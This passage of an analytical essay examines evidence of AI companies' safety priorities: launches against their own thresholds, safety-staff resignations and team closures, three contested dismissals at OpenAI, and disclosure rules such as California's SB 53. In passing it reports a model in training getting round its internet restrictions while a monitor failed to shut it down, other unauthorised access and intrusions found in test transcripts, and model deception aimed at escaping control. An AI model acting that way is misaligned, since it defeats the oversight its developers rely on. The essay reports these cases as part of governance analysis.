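| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | About three weeks | The release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No report | It was not a frontier model |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | None | The framework's wording was ambiguous |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update, February 2026 | Seven days, if it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro | It ran on a model already evaluated |

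In all four cases, the company defended itself by classifying a release or a rule in a way that favoured launching. An outsider can test such a defence by checking whether the company stated its definition before the launch and whether it keeps to that definition when doing so is inconvenient.

### A threshold broken within a week

xAI's honesty threshold is a case where a short gap between two events really does help. The company set its 50% limit on lying in August 2025 and released the coding model that exceeded it, Grok Code Fast 1, a week later. A week is far too short to develop a model. xAI must have had Grok Code Fast 1, or something close to it, while it was finishing the rule.

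This rules out an explanation companies often give for breaking a commitment, that circumstances changed after they made it. xAI may have known the score and decided that the rule did not apply to coding models, as it later said, but then it could have written that exception into the rule. Or it may not have checked the model against the threshold before publishing, which would suggest carelessness more than a deliberate preference for speed. Either way, the threshold did not restrain the company when it mattered. Gallagher also questioned the exception, because a coding model that acts on its own could be more dangerous when it lies than a model that only answers questions.

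xAI's next relevant model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. It complied, but only just. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about three percentage points in either direction, so the result hardly distinguishes this model from one that fails. A score just inside a limit also raises the suspicion that a company kept training or testing until the model passed. One such score is weak evidence of this, but if a company's models repeatedly landed just inside its thresholds, chance would become a poor explanation.

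xAI set the threshold late. At the Seoul summit it had promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but the draft it produced that month consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version followed six months later. xAI had therefore missed a deadline before it broke the rule, and the two failures together are better evidence of its priorities than the one-week gap between the rule and the launch.

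### Whether a hurried review misses dangers

Critics of late reports and rushed launches assume that hurry makes products more dangerous. AI companies have released too few models, with too few known harms, to test this. Drug approvals provide a larger sample of decisions made to a deadline. Since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency has aimed to decide on each application within a fixed number of months.

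*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, when the FDA's decisions cluster, with drugs approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| Given the strongest type of warning | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| At least one form discontinued by the manufacturer | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

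Safety withdrawals are rare, so an odds ratio of 5.5 is less dramatic than it sounds. If 2% of drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, the ratio would imply that about 10% of those approved just before a deadline were. The ends of the confidence interval would imply 3% and 36%. An interval this wide means the result rested on only a few withdrawals, so moving one or two drugs from one group to the other could change it considerably.

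FDA officials objected to the data in a letter to the same journal. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn corrected errors in their data but maintained that drugs approved just before the deadline had more safety problems. The odds ratios in the table come from the original article, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. The 2012 study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues supported the same conclusion with richer data, including safety alerts as well as withdrawals and warnings.

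Hurry may be only part of the explanation. Reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early, while a drug with worrying results takes longer and is more likely to reach the deadline. Drugs approved just before the deadline would then have been riskier even if nobody had rushed. But the 2012 study also found signs that deadlines cut short the final stage of discussion in the FDA's advisory committees, which suggests that hurry was at least part of the cause.

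The same difficulty arises with AI models. Suppose models launched just before a developer conference later caused more incidents than others. Companies might have cut testing short to meet the date, or they might save their most capable and therefore riskiest models for the conference. To tell these explanations apart, an observer would need to know how long each company tested each model and whether testing ended because the schedule required it or because the staff were satisfied.

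Late changes to a model would also be worth recording. According to Keverenge, OpenAI believed that some early reviewers of GPT-6.2 Astra had missed last-minute improvements. If a company changes a model shortly before launch, outsiders need to know which version the company tested, because even a safety report published on launch day can describe an earlier one.

### The most useful release observations

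The best evidence comes from releases where a company had set a date or a rule in advance and then had to choose between keeping to it and safety. The ratings below are judgements based on how many other causes could easily produce each observation.

| Observation | Other common causes | Value as evidence of priorities |
|---|---|---|
| A company withholds a finished model, past a date it had announced, over a danger customers would not notice | Government pressure | High |
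| A company launches a model that breaks its own published condition | Careless drafting, an unstated exception | High |
| A company withholds a model over a fault customers would notice | Ordinary quality control | Moderate |
| A company repeatedly launches before publishing its safety reports | Too few staff, slow legal review | Moderate |
| A company publishes a report on launch day | A legal requirement | Low |
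| A company announces a delay without having given a date before | An unready product, too few computers | Low |
| A company launches within days of a competitor | Chance, a shared calendar | Low |

A safety report can be late because a company has too few staff, even if the company didn't decide to put speed first in that particular launch. Understaffing is a weaker excuse when reports are repeatedly late, because the company has decided several times not to hire more people or wait. Ten launches with reports three weeks late are therefore much stronger evidence that a company puts speed first than one such launch.

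Observers should also count the launches a company did not delay. If OpenAI cancels one model after failed tests, the importance of that decision depends on how many other models it released despite similar failures. Companies have reason to publicise their caution, so outsiders can see most cancellations, but they can learn that a released model failed a test only if the company reports it.

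## Staff departures and dissolved safety teams

A researcher who resigns over safety makes a personal sacrifice, often of money and influence, whereas the losses from a delayed launch fall on the company. That sacrifice is evidence that the researcher sincerely thinks something is wrong. Outsiders still have to judge how much the researcher could have known and whether the company's priorities were really the reason for leaving.

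### What a leaver gives up

On 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI presented GPT-4o, its co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever announced he was leaving. Jan Leike followed within hours. They had led Superalignment, a team that worked on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and OpenAI closed the team that week.

Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, argued that people who feared AI would not lightly give up safety jobs at OpenAI. The company had the best models to study, and its staff would be among the first to know if a dangerous system appeared. He reasoned that someone who thought the danger was real would leave only after concluding that the company had abandoned its commitment to safety. He also considered whether the team had become obsolete and its leaders were trying to stay relevant, but rejected this because both leaders could have moved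 to equally well-paid work on making AI more capable.

The argument depends on how good their alternatives were. Leike joined Anthropic two weeks later to do similar work, and Sutskever founded his own AI company in June, so both gave up less than Salib supposed. When several companies compete for the same researchers, a modest preference is enough to explain a move. John Schulman, who took over OpenAI's alignment work after Leike, left for Anthropic in August 2024, then left Anthropic for another start-up six months later. Anyone who takes his first move as a judgment on safety at OpenAI needs a reason not to read the second the same way about Anthropic.

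Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, made a clearer sacrifice when he left in April 2024. He refused to sign the company's exit agreement, even though he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, or 85% of his family's wealth. Someone leaving only for a better offer would have signed, so his refusal is evidence that he had other reasons to leave.

Money can also affect when people leave. Employees of a private company earn their shares over several years and can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale. OpenAI announced in early June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (秦, 2026). An expected listing gives some employees a reason to stay, while those who have already sold enough shares can afford to leave.

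Employees often finish a project before they resign, and some are exhausted by the time it ships. Departures may therefore be more common after launches even at a company that takes safety seriously.

### Agreements not to criticise

The agreement Kokotajlo refused to sign prohibited departing employees from ever criticising OpenAI or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known about the provision allowing it. Vox then published corporate documents, signed by Altman in 2023, that gave the company the power to take back shares. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI dropped the terms and told most former employees they were free to speak.

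Agreements that deter departing staff from criticizing a company make their silence harder to interpret. Suppose 40% of people who leave over safety say so publicly when free to, and nobody else gives that reason. A reader who starts with a 30% estimate that someone left over safety should lower it to 20% if that person says nothing. If an agreement reduces the share who speak out to 5%, the same silence lowers the estimate only to 29%.

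The agreements also distort comparisons over time. More former employees criticised OpenAI after May 2024, but some of them would have kept quiet under the old terms, so the increase is not a reliable measure of how the company's priorities changed.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had included such clauses in some severance agreements, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

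Owning shares can discourage employees from criticizing their company even without a written ban, since criticism that hurts the company also lowers the value of their own shares. Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal found in a 2016 study that companies granted more stock options to ordinary staff while misreporting their accounts. Among these companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations.

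### What happens after directors leave

AI companies have lost too few safety leaders for anyone to measure what usually follows. *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Angie Low and René Stulz, 2017) examined a much larger sample of independent directors who left company boards unexpectedly. They see confidential information but do not work for the company, and their reputations suffer if it gets into trouble.

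After surprise departures, companies had weaker profits and share prices and made worse acquisitions. They were also more likely to correct their accounts, face shareholder lawsuits and suffer extreme falls in their share price. Share prices fell when a departure became public, so investors took it as bad news.

The directors might have caused these problems by leaving, since a board may work less well without an experienced member. To check this, the researchers looked at companies whose directors had died, because a death also removes a board member but is not a decision to leave before expected trouble. The results suggested that the directors who resigned had mostly anticipated trouble rather than caused it.

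The same distinction matters for AI companies. If a safety team's leader resigns and an accident follows, the leader may have foreseen it, or the team may have missed a danger because nobody was in charge.

Departures of ordinary staff are also informative, at least in large numbers. Qin Li, Ben Lourie, Alexander Nekrasov and Terry Shevlin used employees' online profiles to measure turnover and found that companies with higher turnover had lower profitability and sales growth in the following quarter. But poor performance is a much broader outcome than neglect of safety, and people leave struggling companies for many reasons.

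### How often someone leaves after a launch

The coincidence formula shows how little it takes for a departure to follow a launch. With 100 safety staff and yearly turnover of 15%, a company loses 15 of them a year. The chance that at least one leaves in the 14 days after a launch is:

1 − exp(−15 × 14/365) = 44%

AI companies do not usually publish turnover figures for their safety staff. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers' careers, estimated in 2025 how many employees remained at each company after two years. Spreading those losses evenly over the two years gives a rough yearly rate for all staff. The last two columns show what that rate would mean for a hypothetical safety team of 100.

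| Company | Still there after two years | Implied yearly turnover | Chance that someone leaves within 14 days of a launch | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 34% | 2.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 37% | 2.7 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 54% | 1.9 |

OpenAI's safety staff have sometimes left much faster than its other employees. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that about 16 of some 30 people working on the long-term risks of AI remained. At OpenAI's general rate of turnover, about four would have left in the first eight months of that year, rather than about 14. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and decided for himself who counted. The departures were also not independent, since people often follow a respected manager out or leave when their team closes. Even so, a gap this large is better evidence that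 something was wrong than the date of any one resignation.

It is just as easy to start from a departure and find a release shortly before it. At OpenAI's recent pace, a randomly chosen date has almost a two in three chance of falling within 14 days after the release of a new or updated model.

Coincidental departures are rarer in a smaller group. If a company has five safety leaders and loses one a year on average, the chance that one leaves in the fortnight after a given launch is only about 4%, and the highest possible likelihood ratio is about 27. But these figures hold only if the observer decides who counts as a leader before anyone leaves, because news headlines tend to overstate the seniority of people who leave.

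On 9 July 2026, for example, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that a senior safety and policy executive would leave on 24 July. That was the leaving date of Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, who studied the long-term effects of AI. The next day, news broke that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, was also leaving. Anyone counting departures by headline would have recorded two safety chiefs in two days, although only Heidecke led safety systems.

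### Resignations in 2024

Leike waited until 17 May to explain his resignation. He wrote that Superalignment had struggled to get computing power, and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The first complaint could be checked, because OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing resources when it created the team in July 2023. People familiar with the team's work later told reporters that it never received that share. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

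Sutskever gave no such reason. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, and that he was leaving for a project that meant a great deal to him. The exit terms were still in force, so his praise is weak evidence that he was satisfied. But he had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023 before supporting his return, and a breakdown in trust over that could explain his departure whether or not OpenAI still cared about safety.

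Both men already had reasons to leave before GPT-4o launched. Leike described months of frustration, and Sutskever's position had been difficult for half a year. If the launch affected when they left, they may have waited until it was over.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for highly capable AI, resigned that October after more than six years. He thought neither OpenAI nor any competitor was ready, and he also cited limits on what he could publish. His departure is therefore evidence about the company's openness as well as its caution.

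### Four resignations with different reasons

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026, four days after the launch of Claude Opus 4.6 and 15 days before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. In a public letter, he warned that the world was in peril from AI and other crises, and wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He planned to study poetry. Anthropic thanked him for his research and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

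Sharma may well have known about the coming change to the safety framework, since drafts were already circulating. But he did not mention it or any other decision, and he also criticized himself and society. An outsider who used his resignation to explain the change, which came two weeks later, would be attributing to him a reason he did not give.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in the New York Times that people had confided in the chatbot because they assumed it had no ulterior motive. She feared that advertising would give the company a growing incentive to exploit what users had told the chatbot. OpenAI had said that advertisers would not see conversations or influence answers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow those rules but doubted that the rules would last.

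The timing of her departure is informative because she chose it and named the decision she objected to. But her complaint was about revenue and privacy, so it is weaker evidence of how OpenAI tests its models for severe risks.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned on 7 March 2026, about a week after the company announced an agreement with the Pentagon. She thought surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons deserved more deliberation, and objected that OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its limits. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Altman had already admitted that the company rushed the deal, and his admission is better evidence of haste than her resignation.

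Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September. In posts on X that reached more than 100 million people, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted.

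Coxon did not work on a safety team. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) describes his three years at the two companies in pre-training research, the first and largest stage of building a model. He was therefore well placed to see how fast the companies were moving, but perhaps less well placed to know how their safety teams were responding. However, nobody could dismiss his warning as a safety researcher's request for more funding.

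His posts appeared a week after Anthropic launched a model and five days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic was launching models so often around that time that almost any date would have been close to a launch, and his complaint was about the race as a whole.

### David Robinson's essay

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI's safety team, where he led transparency work. He wrote that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", it was not taking the care he thought necessary (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where slow planning and several layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI said it was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers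 and making sure its models did not outgrow its ability to manage them.

Robinson's role makes his account unusually valuable. He led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and oversaw 12 of its safety reports, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He had therefore repeatedly seen what happened when testing conflicted with a launch date.

He also gave details that other people could check. He wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control, a claim that colleagues with that experience could contradict. He described how a model in training had got round its internet restrictions, and how the monitoring system had alerted staff but had not shut the model down as it was designed to. OpenAI itself had reported that incident.

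The same details help to date the essay. In late September, OpenAI paused training because a model had accessed the internet without authorisation. If Robinson was describing that incident, he finished the essay only days before it was published, though he may have decided to leave much earlier.

Many readers responded by questioning his finances. Some wanted every employee who cited conscience for leaving to disclose how many shares they held and had sold. Others suspected that frightening claims about AI were a way to promote OpenAI's listing. In reply, some readers said that people often speak out only once they can afford to, and that this doesn't make their claims false. Disclosure would help show how much a departing employee gave up, but not whether the monitoring system had failed.

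### What the date, the role and the reason add

| Leaver | Nearby event | What the role let them see | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, 2024 | GPT-4o, one day before | Research and board decisions | A personal project |
| Leike, 2024 | GPT-4o, within days | The safety team's resources | Too little computing power, products first |
| Sharma, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, four days before | Research on safeguards | A world in peril, values hard to follow |
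| Hitzig, 2026 | First advertisements, the same day | Research at OpenAI | Incentives created by advertising |
| Kalinowski, 2026 | Pentagon deal, about a week before | Hardware and robotics | A rushed deal without clear limits |
| Coxon, 2026 | Two launches in the previous week | How the companies develop models | A race that puts safety second |
| Robinson, 2026 | A cancelled launch, five days before | Safety reports and the framework | Too little care between launches |

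Dates are most informative for Hitzig and Kalinowski, because both connected their departure to a particular decision. The launches near the other departures add almost nothing, and some suggest conflicting conclusions. A timeline could make Robinson's departure look like a protest against OpenAI, even though he published his essay in the same week that the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over failed safety tests.

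A departing employee's role affects how much weight their stated reason for leaving deserves, though the role itself is not evidence of the company's priorities. Leike knew how much computing power his team received, so a complaint from him about that deserves more weight than the same complaint from Kalinowski would. Neither a safety researcher nor a robotics engineer would necessarily have known the terms of the Pentagon contract.

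A stated reason is most useful when it includes a claim that others can check. "Safety came second" might mean that a company broke a promise, or only that it rejected one team's request. "The team did not receive the 20% it was promised" concerns a specific promise, and internal records could show whether it is true.

Achiam's departure shows that outsiders can disregard the reason an employee gives for leaving. In July he said that he had no particular reason and had been thinking about leaving for a long time. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, nevertheless called his departure a typical case of an exodus of safety staff. That reading had some basis, since Achiam had lost his team five months earlier. But in October he publicly criticised OpenAI for giving too little information about the three researchers it had dismissed. Since he was evidently willing to criticise the company,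 his milder explanation in July is easier to believe.

### Teams that OpenAI closed or merged

Departures and reorganisations often happen together, but a resignation is the employee's decision and a reorganisation is the company's. OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety work.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What happened to the work or staff |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Closed Superalignment after ten months | Other research teams took it on |
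| October 2024 | Disbanded Brundage's team | Staff moved to other departments |
| Early 2025 | Moved the head of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, to another job | Several teams shared the work |
| February 2026 | Closed Mission Alignment, Achiam's team | Staff continued similar work elsewhere, OpenAI said |
| July 2026 | Merged its safety and research organisations | Safety teams reported to a new vice president of research and safety |

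In the 2026 merger, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, noted that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader twice in less than two years. Heidecke, the head of safety, left after the restructuring, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. Without a stated reason from Heidecke, the sequence could mean that he left in protest at the merger, that the job no longer appealed to him, or that OpenAI arranged the merger because he was already leaving.

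After the merger, safety researchers who work beside the people training a model may learn of problems sooner and get them fixed more easily. They may also find it harder to object when their manager is responsible for delivering the model. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to compare the safety teams' staff, computing power and authority to stop a launch before and after the merger.

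OpenAI's later conduct offers a little evidence about that authority. Less than three months after the merger, the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. At least in that case, safety tests could still stop a launch when safety work was part of the research organisation. But the Hugging Face break-in had made everyone more cautious by then, and a separate safety organisation might have done the same or more.

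The change in Achiam's role is a better reason for concern. According to 吕, Achiam lost the power to review new products before launch after OpenAI closed his team. If that is right, it would be useful to know who, if anyone, received that power.

The date a staff change becomes public can mislead. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, moved to another role at the company three weeks before he announced it on LinkedIn on 14 April 2025. His announcement came on the day OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and the day before it published a new safety framework, which makes the three events look like a coordinated retreat. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Candela had helped to prepare the new framework and that a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, now handled governance.

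A reorganisation may also have nothing to do with AI. In March 2023, Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's responsible AI principles, as part of 10,000 layoffs it had announced in January. The news broke the day before OpenAI released GPT-4, the model behind Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The launch cannot explain the layoffs, although Microsoft still chose which teams to cut.

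### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken "the trust essential to our work".

Unlike people who resign, the three dismissed employees did not choose to give anything up, so their departures are not evidence of what they believed. The dismissals are evidence of what OpenAI was willing to lose, but only if outsiders know what OpenAI thought the employees had done.

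Accounts of why OpenAI fired the safety team members differ. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that Korbak said a manager told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's outside investigation of the break-in, and said talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. Balesni believed OpenAI had put its near-term corporate interests ahead of safety.

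OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the break-in. It later stated that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers answered the accusations on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of a September article about a new design that would make models harder to monitor. They argued that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. Wang said that the company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. She said that when she opened a sensitive email by accident,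 she told the executive within minutes.

The two sides disagree less about the central accusation than it seems. The letter acknowledges that Balesni shared material with people outside the company after removing sensitive details, and that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation. The two sides therefore dispute whether the remaining material was confidential and whether a clear rule prohibited sharing it. OpenAI could be sincere on both points and still have punished Balesni more harshly than it would have punished someone whose work was less inconvenient.

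Constantin (2026) later reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Using that setting is consistent with hiding a leak, but many people who discuss security use it routinely. The researchers said they had never given confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

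OpenAI also had a recent reason to be strict. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A company that had just found a suspected spy might treat any unexplained contact with outsiders more severely.

All three worked on safety, which may be less suspicious than it looks because safety researchers talk to outside organisations as part of their jobs. If safety staff made up a tenth of the employees who might have been caught, the chance that three picked at random would all come from safety would be one in 1,000. If they made up half of the employees with regular outside contacts, and the three were picked from that group, the chance would be one in eight. The three had also worked together before, so an investigation of one could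 easily lead to the others.

OpenAI's treatment of outside evaluators will be better evidence of its priorities than the date of the dismissals. On 12 September, Altman had promised evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, and the researchers feared that the company would use the dismissals to end or restrict METR's work. OpenAI could protect its secrets by writing clearer rules while still keeping the promise, so narrowing the evaluators' access would suggest that it wanted less scrutiny.

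Robinson's essay appeared two days after news of the dismissals, but the two should not count as independent evidence because both followed from the summer's security failures. Korbak and Balesni were involved in the investigation of those failures, and Robinson cited the failures among his reasons.

### Evidence from people who stayed

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. According to Constantin, their letter also said that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and that the executives had answered that tests needed to move quickly so models could ship on time.

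If this account is accurate, it is more direct evidence of OpenAI's priorities than any resignation. It includes the executives' answer, in which they state a choice between careful testing and the launch schedule. The public record of Robbie Miller's warning at Uber doesn't include an answer from executives. The lawmakers took the account from the New York Times, so outsiders have it third-hand, and the full exchange might show that executives added other safeguards or disputed the warning. OpenAI did not mention the warning when it replied to an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

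Employees who stay also outnumber those who leave. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development. Signing openly carries some risk for someone who still relies on the company for a salary, though less than resigning does. The signatures are better evidence than a handful of departures of how widely staff shared the concern. However, a departing insider such as Robinson can provide details that a petition leaves out.

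## Disclosure rules that would make dates reliable evidence

Medical researchers could once choose a trial's stated purpose after seeing its results. A team testing a heart drug might measure deaths, strokes, heart attacks and blood pressure, find an improvement in only one, and present that one as the purpose of the trial. Readers of the published article couldn't tell that the purpose had been chosen afterwards.

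When researchers register a clinical trial, they enter its primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment, in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. The database keeps every version of the entry with its date. Researchers can still change the outcome, but anyone can see when they changed it and whether the trial had already ended.

### Heart trials before and after registration

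*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 on had been registered before publication, and only two (8%) found such a benefit.

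The trials' other results support registration as the cause. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, the treatment significantly improved a measure of heart health other than the declared one. If those researchers had been free to pick their main outcome afterwards, almost half of the trials might have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin also tested other explanations for the drop in favourable results. The share of trials using placebos hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after), so a shift towards comparing drugs with effective treatments is an unlikely explanation. Industry was involved in 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have raised the number of favourable results.

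But every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Companies were bringing fewer new heart drugs to market, and standard care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. Also, 18 of the 25 registered trials received their first funding before 2000, so their researchers must have registered them after the work had begun. Late registration can still restrain researchers who have not seen the results, but less reliably than registration at the start.

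A success rate of 8% is low even for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covered 120 very large trials, of which 33 (28%) favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. The two samples cover different diseases and periods, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of registration.

Many researchers also ignore the rules. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with the researchers' original plans. Only nine had reported their outcomes correctly. The others had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so, with more than 350 additions in total. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Goldacre found in 2020 that sponsors had posted results within the legal one-year deadline for only 41% of 4,209 trials. The US government could have fined late sponsors thousands of dollars a day but had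 not fined any. Registration made violations easy to find, but someone still had to look for them and be able to punish them.

### What a rule needs

The same approach could work for AI companies, whose outside readers make several errors that a good rule would prevent.

Readers who have only a public date often mistake it for the decision date. A rule requiring companies to file both dates soon after the event would remedy this. Research on stock option grants showed how much prompt filing matters. A delay can often mislead even when an AI company hides nothing. When OpenAI was late to disclose that it had resumed training, a short pause looked like a long one.

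Readers also judge a company by the events they happen to hear about. Suppose a company announces that it cancelled three launches after failed safety tests. If four models failed, it held back three-quarters of them, but if 30 failed, it held back only a tenth and released 27. A rule therefore has to cover every event of a given type, including those that make the company look bad or seem uninteresting. A complete list would also give observers the base rates they need for the coincidence formula, so they wouldn't have to rely on automated trackers.

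A company should also give its reason for each change when it makes the change. This helps readers recognise when several changes share a cause, such as a new law. The reason may be false, but a company that gives it before anyone has complained can't adapt it to the complaint. OpenAI mentioned its work with DARPA as a reason for removing its ban on military use only after the press had noticed the removal. If OpenAI had published that explanation with the change, fewer people would have suspected that it was invented.

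Whether a company sets or changes a rule before it learns a test result matters more than whether it does so before a launch. Outsiders still do not know whether Anthropic had already found that it could not meet its security standard when it narrowed the standard's wording in May 2025. They would know if Anthropic had filed the date of its security assessment. A company should therefore commit to a threshold before it tests a model, and file the date on which it learned the result.

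Finally, someone outside the company has to check the record, partly because companies do not know everything their models have done. Anthropic found its three intrusions by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, that the search had missed. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious. The obligation to show METR the records led Anthropic to find the fourth intrusion itself.

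### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the American law that comes closest to these requirements. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they make a "material modification", they have 30 days to publish the new text and a justification for it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The law does not define "material". Anthropic called its narrower security standard a minor revision to a footnote, and a company that considers a change minor might conclude that it doesn't have to justify it. Companies also don't have to give the decision date or keep the old text online, and 30 days is long enough for a launch to happen between the change and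 its publication.

This rule doesn't cover usage policies. A developer has to describe the general restrictions on a model's use when it deploys the model, but it doesn't have to report later changes to them. If SB 53 had been in force when OpenAI deleted its ban on military use, OpenAI would not have had to file anything.

The deadline for safety reports is much stricter. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), another law firm, notes that developers must publish their transparency report by the time they deploy the model. The report must include the release date, and large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. In principle this reduces the report lag to zero. Google would have found it hard to argue that its "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was exempt. The law does not count access given mainly to develop or evaluate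 a model as deployment, but any member of the public could use this model.

California's incident-reporting rule requires the right information but covers few incidents. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must give the date of the incident and say whether it arose from internal use of a model. But *SB 53* counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, where a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The only other incident it counts is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The reports are confidential,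 and the yearly summaries the office will publish from 2027 will be anonymized, so readers won't be able to use them to put one company's events in order.

The whistleblower provisions create dated records inside companies. Large developers must offer an anonymous channel for safety concerns, send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who raised the concern, and report concerns and responses to officers and directors at least every quarter. If Uber had been under such a rule, there would have been a series of dated replies to Robbie Miller's email.

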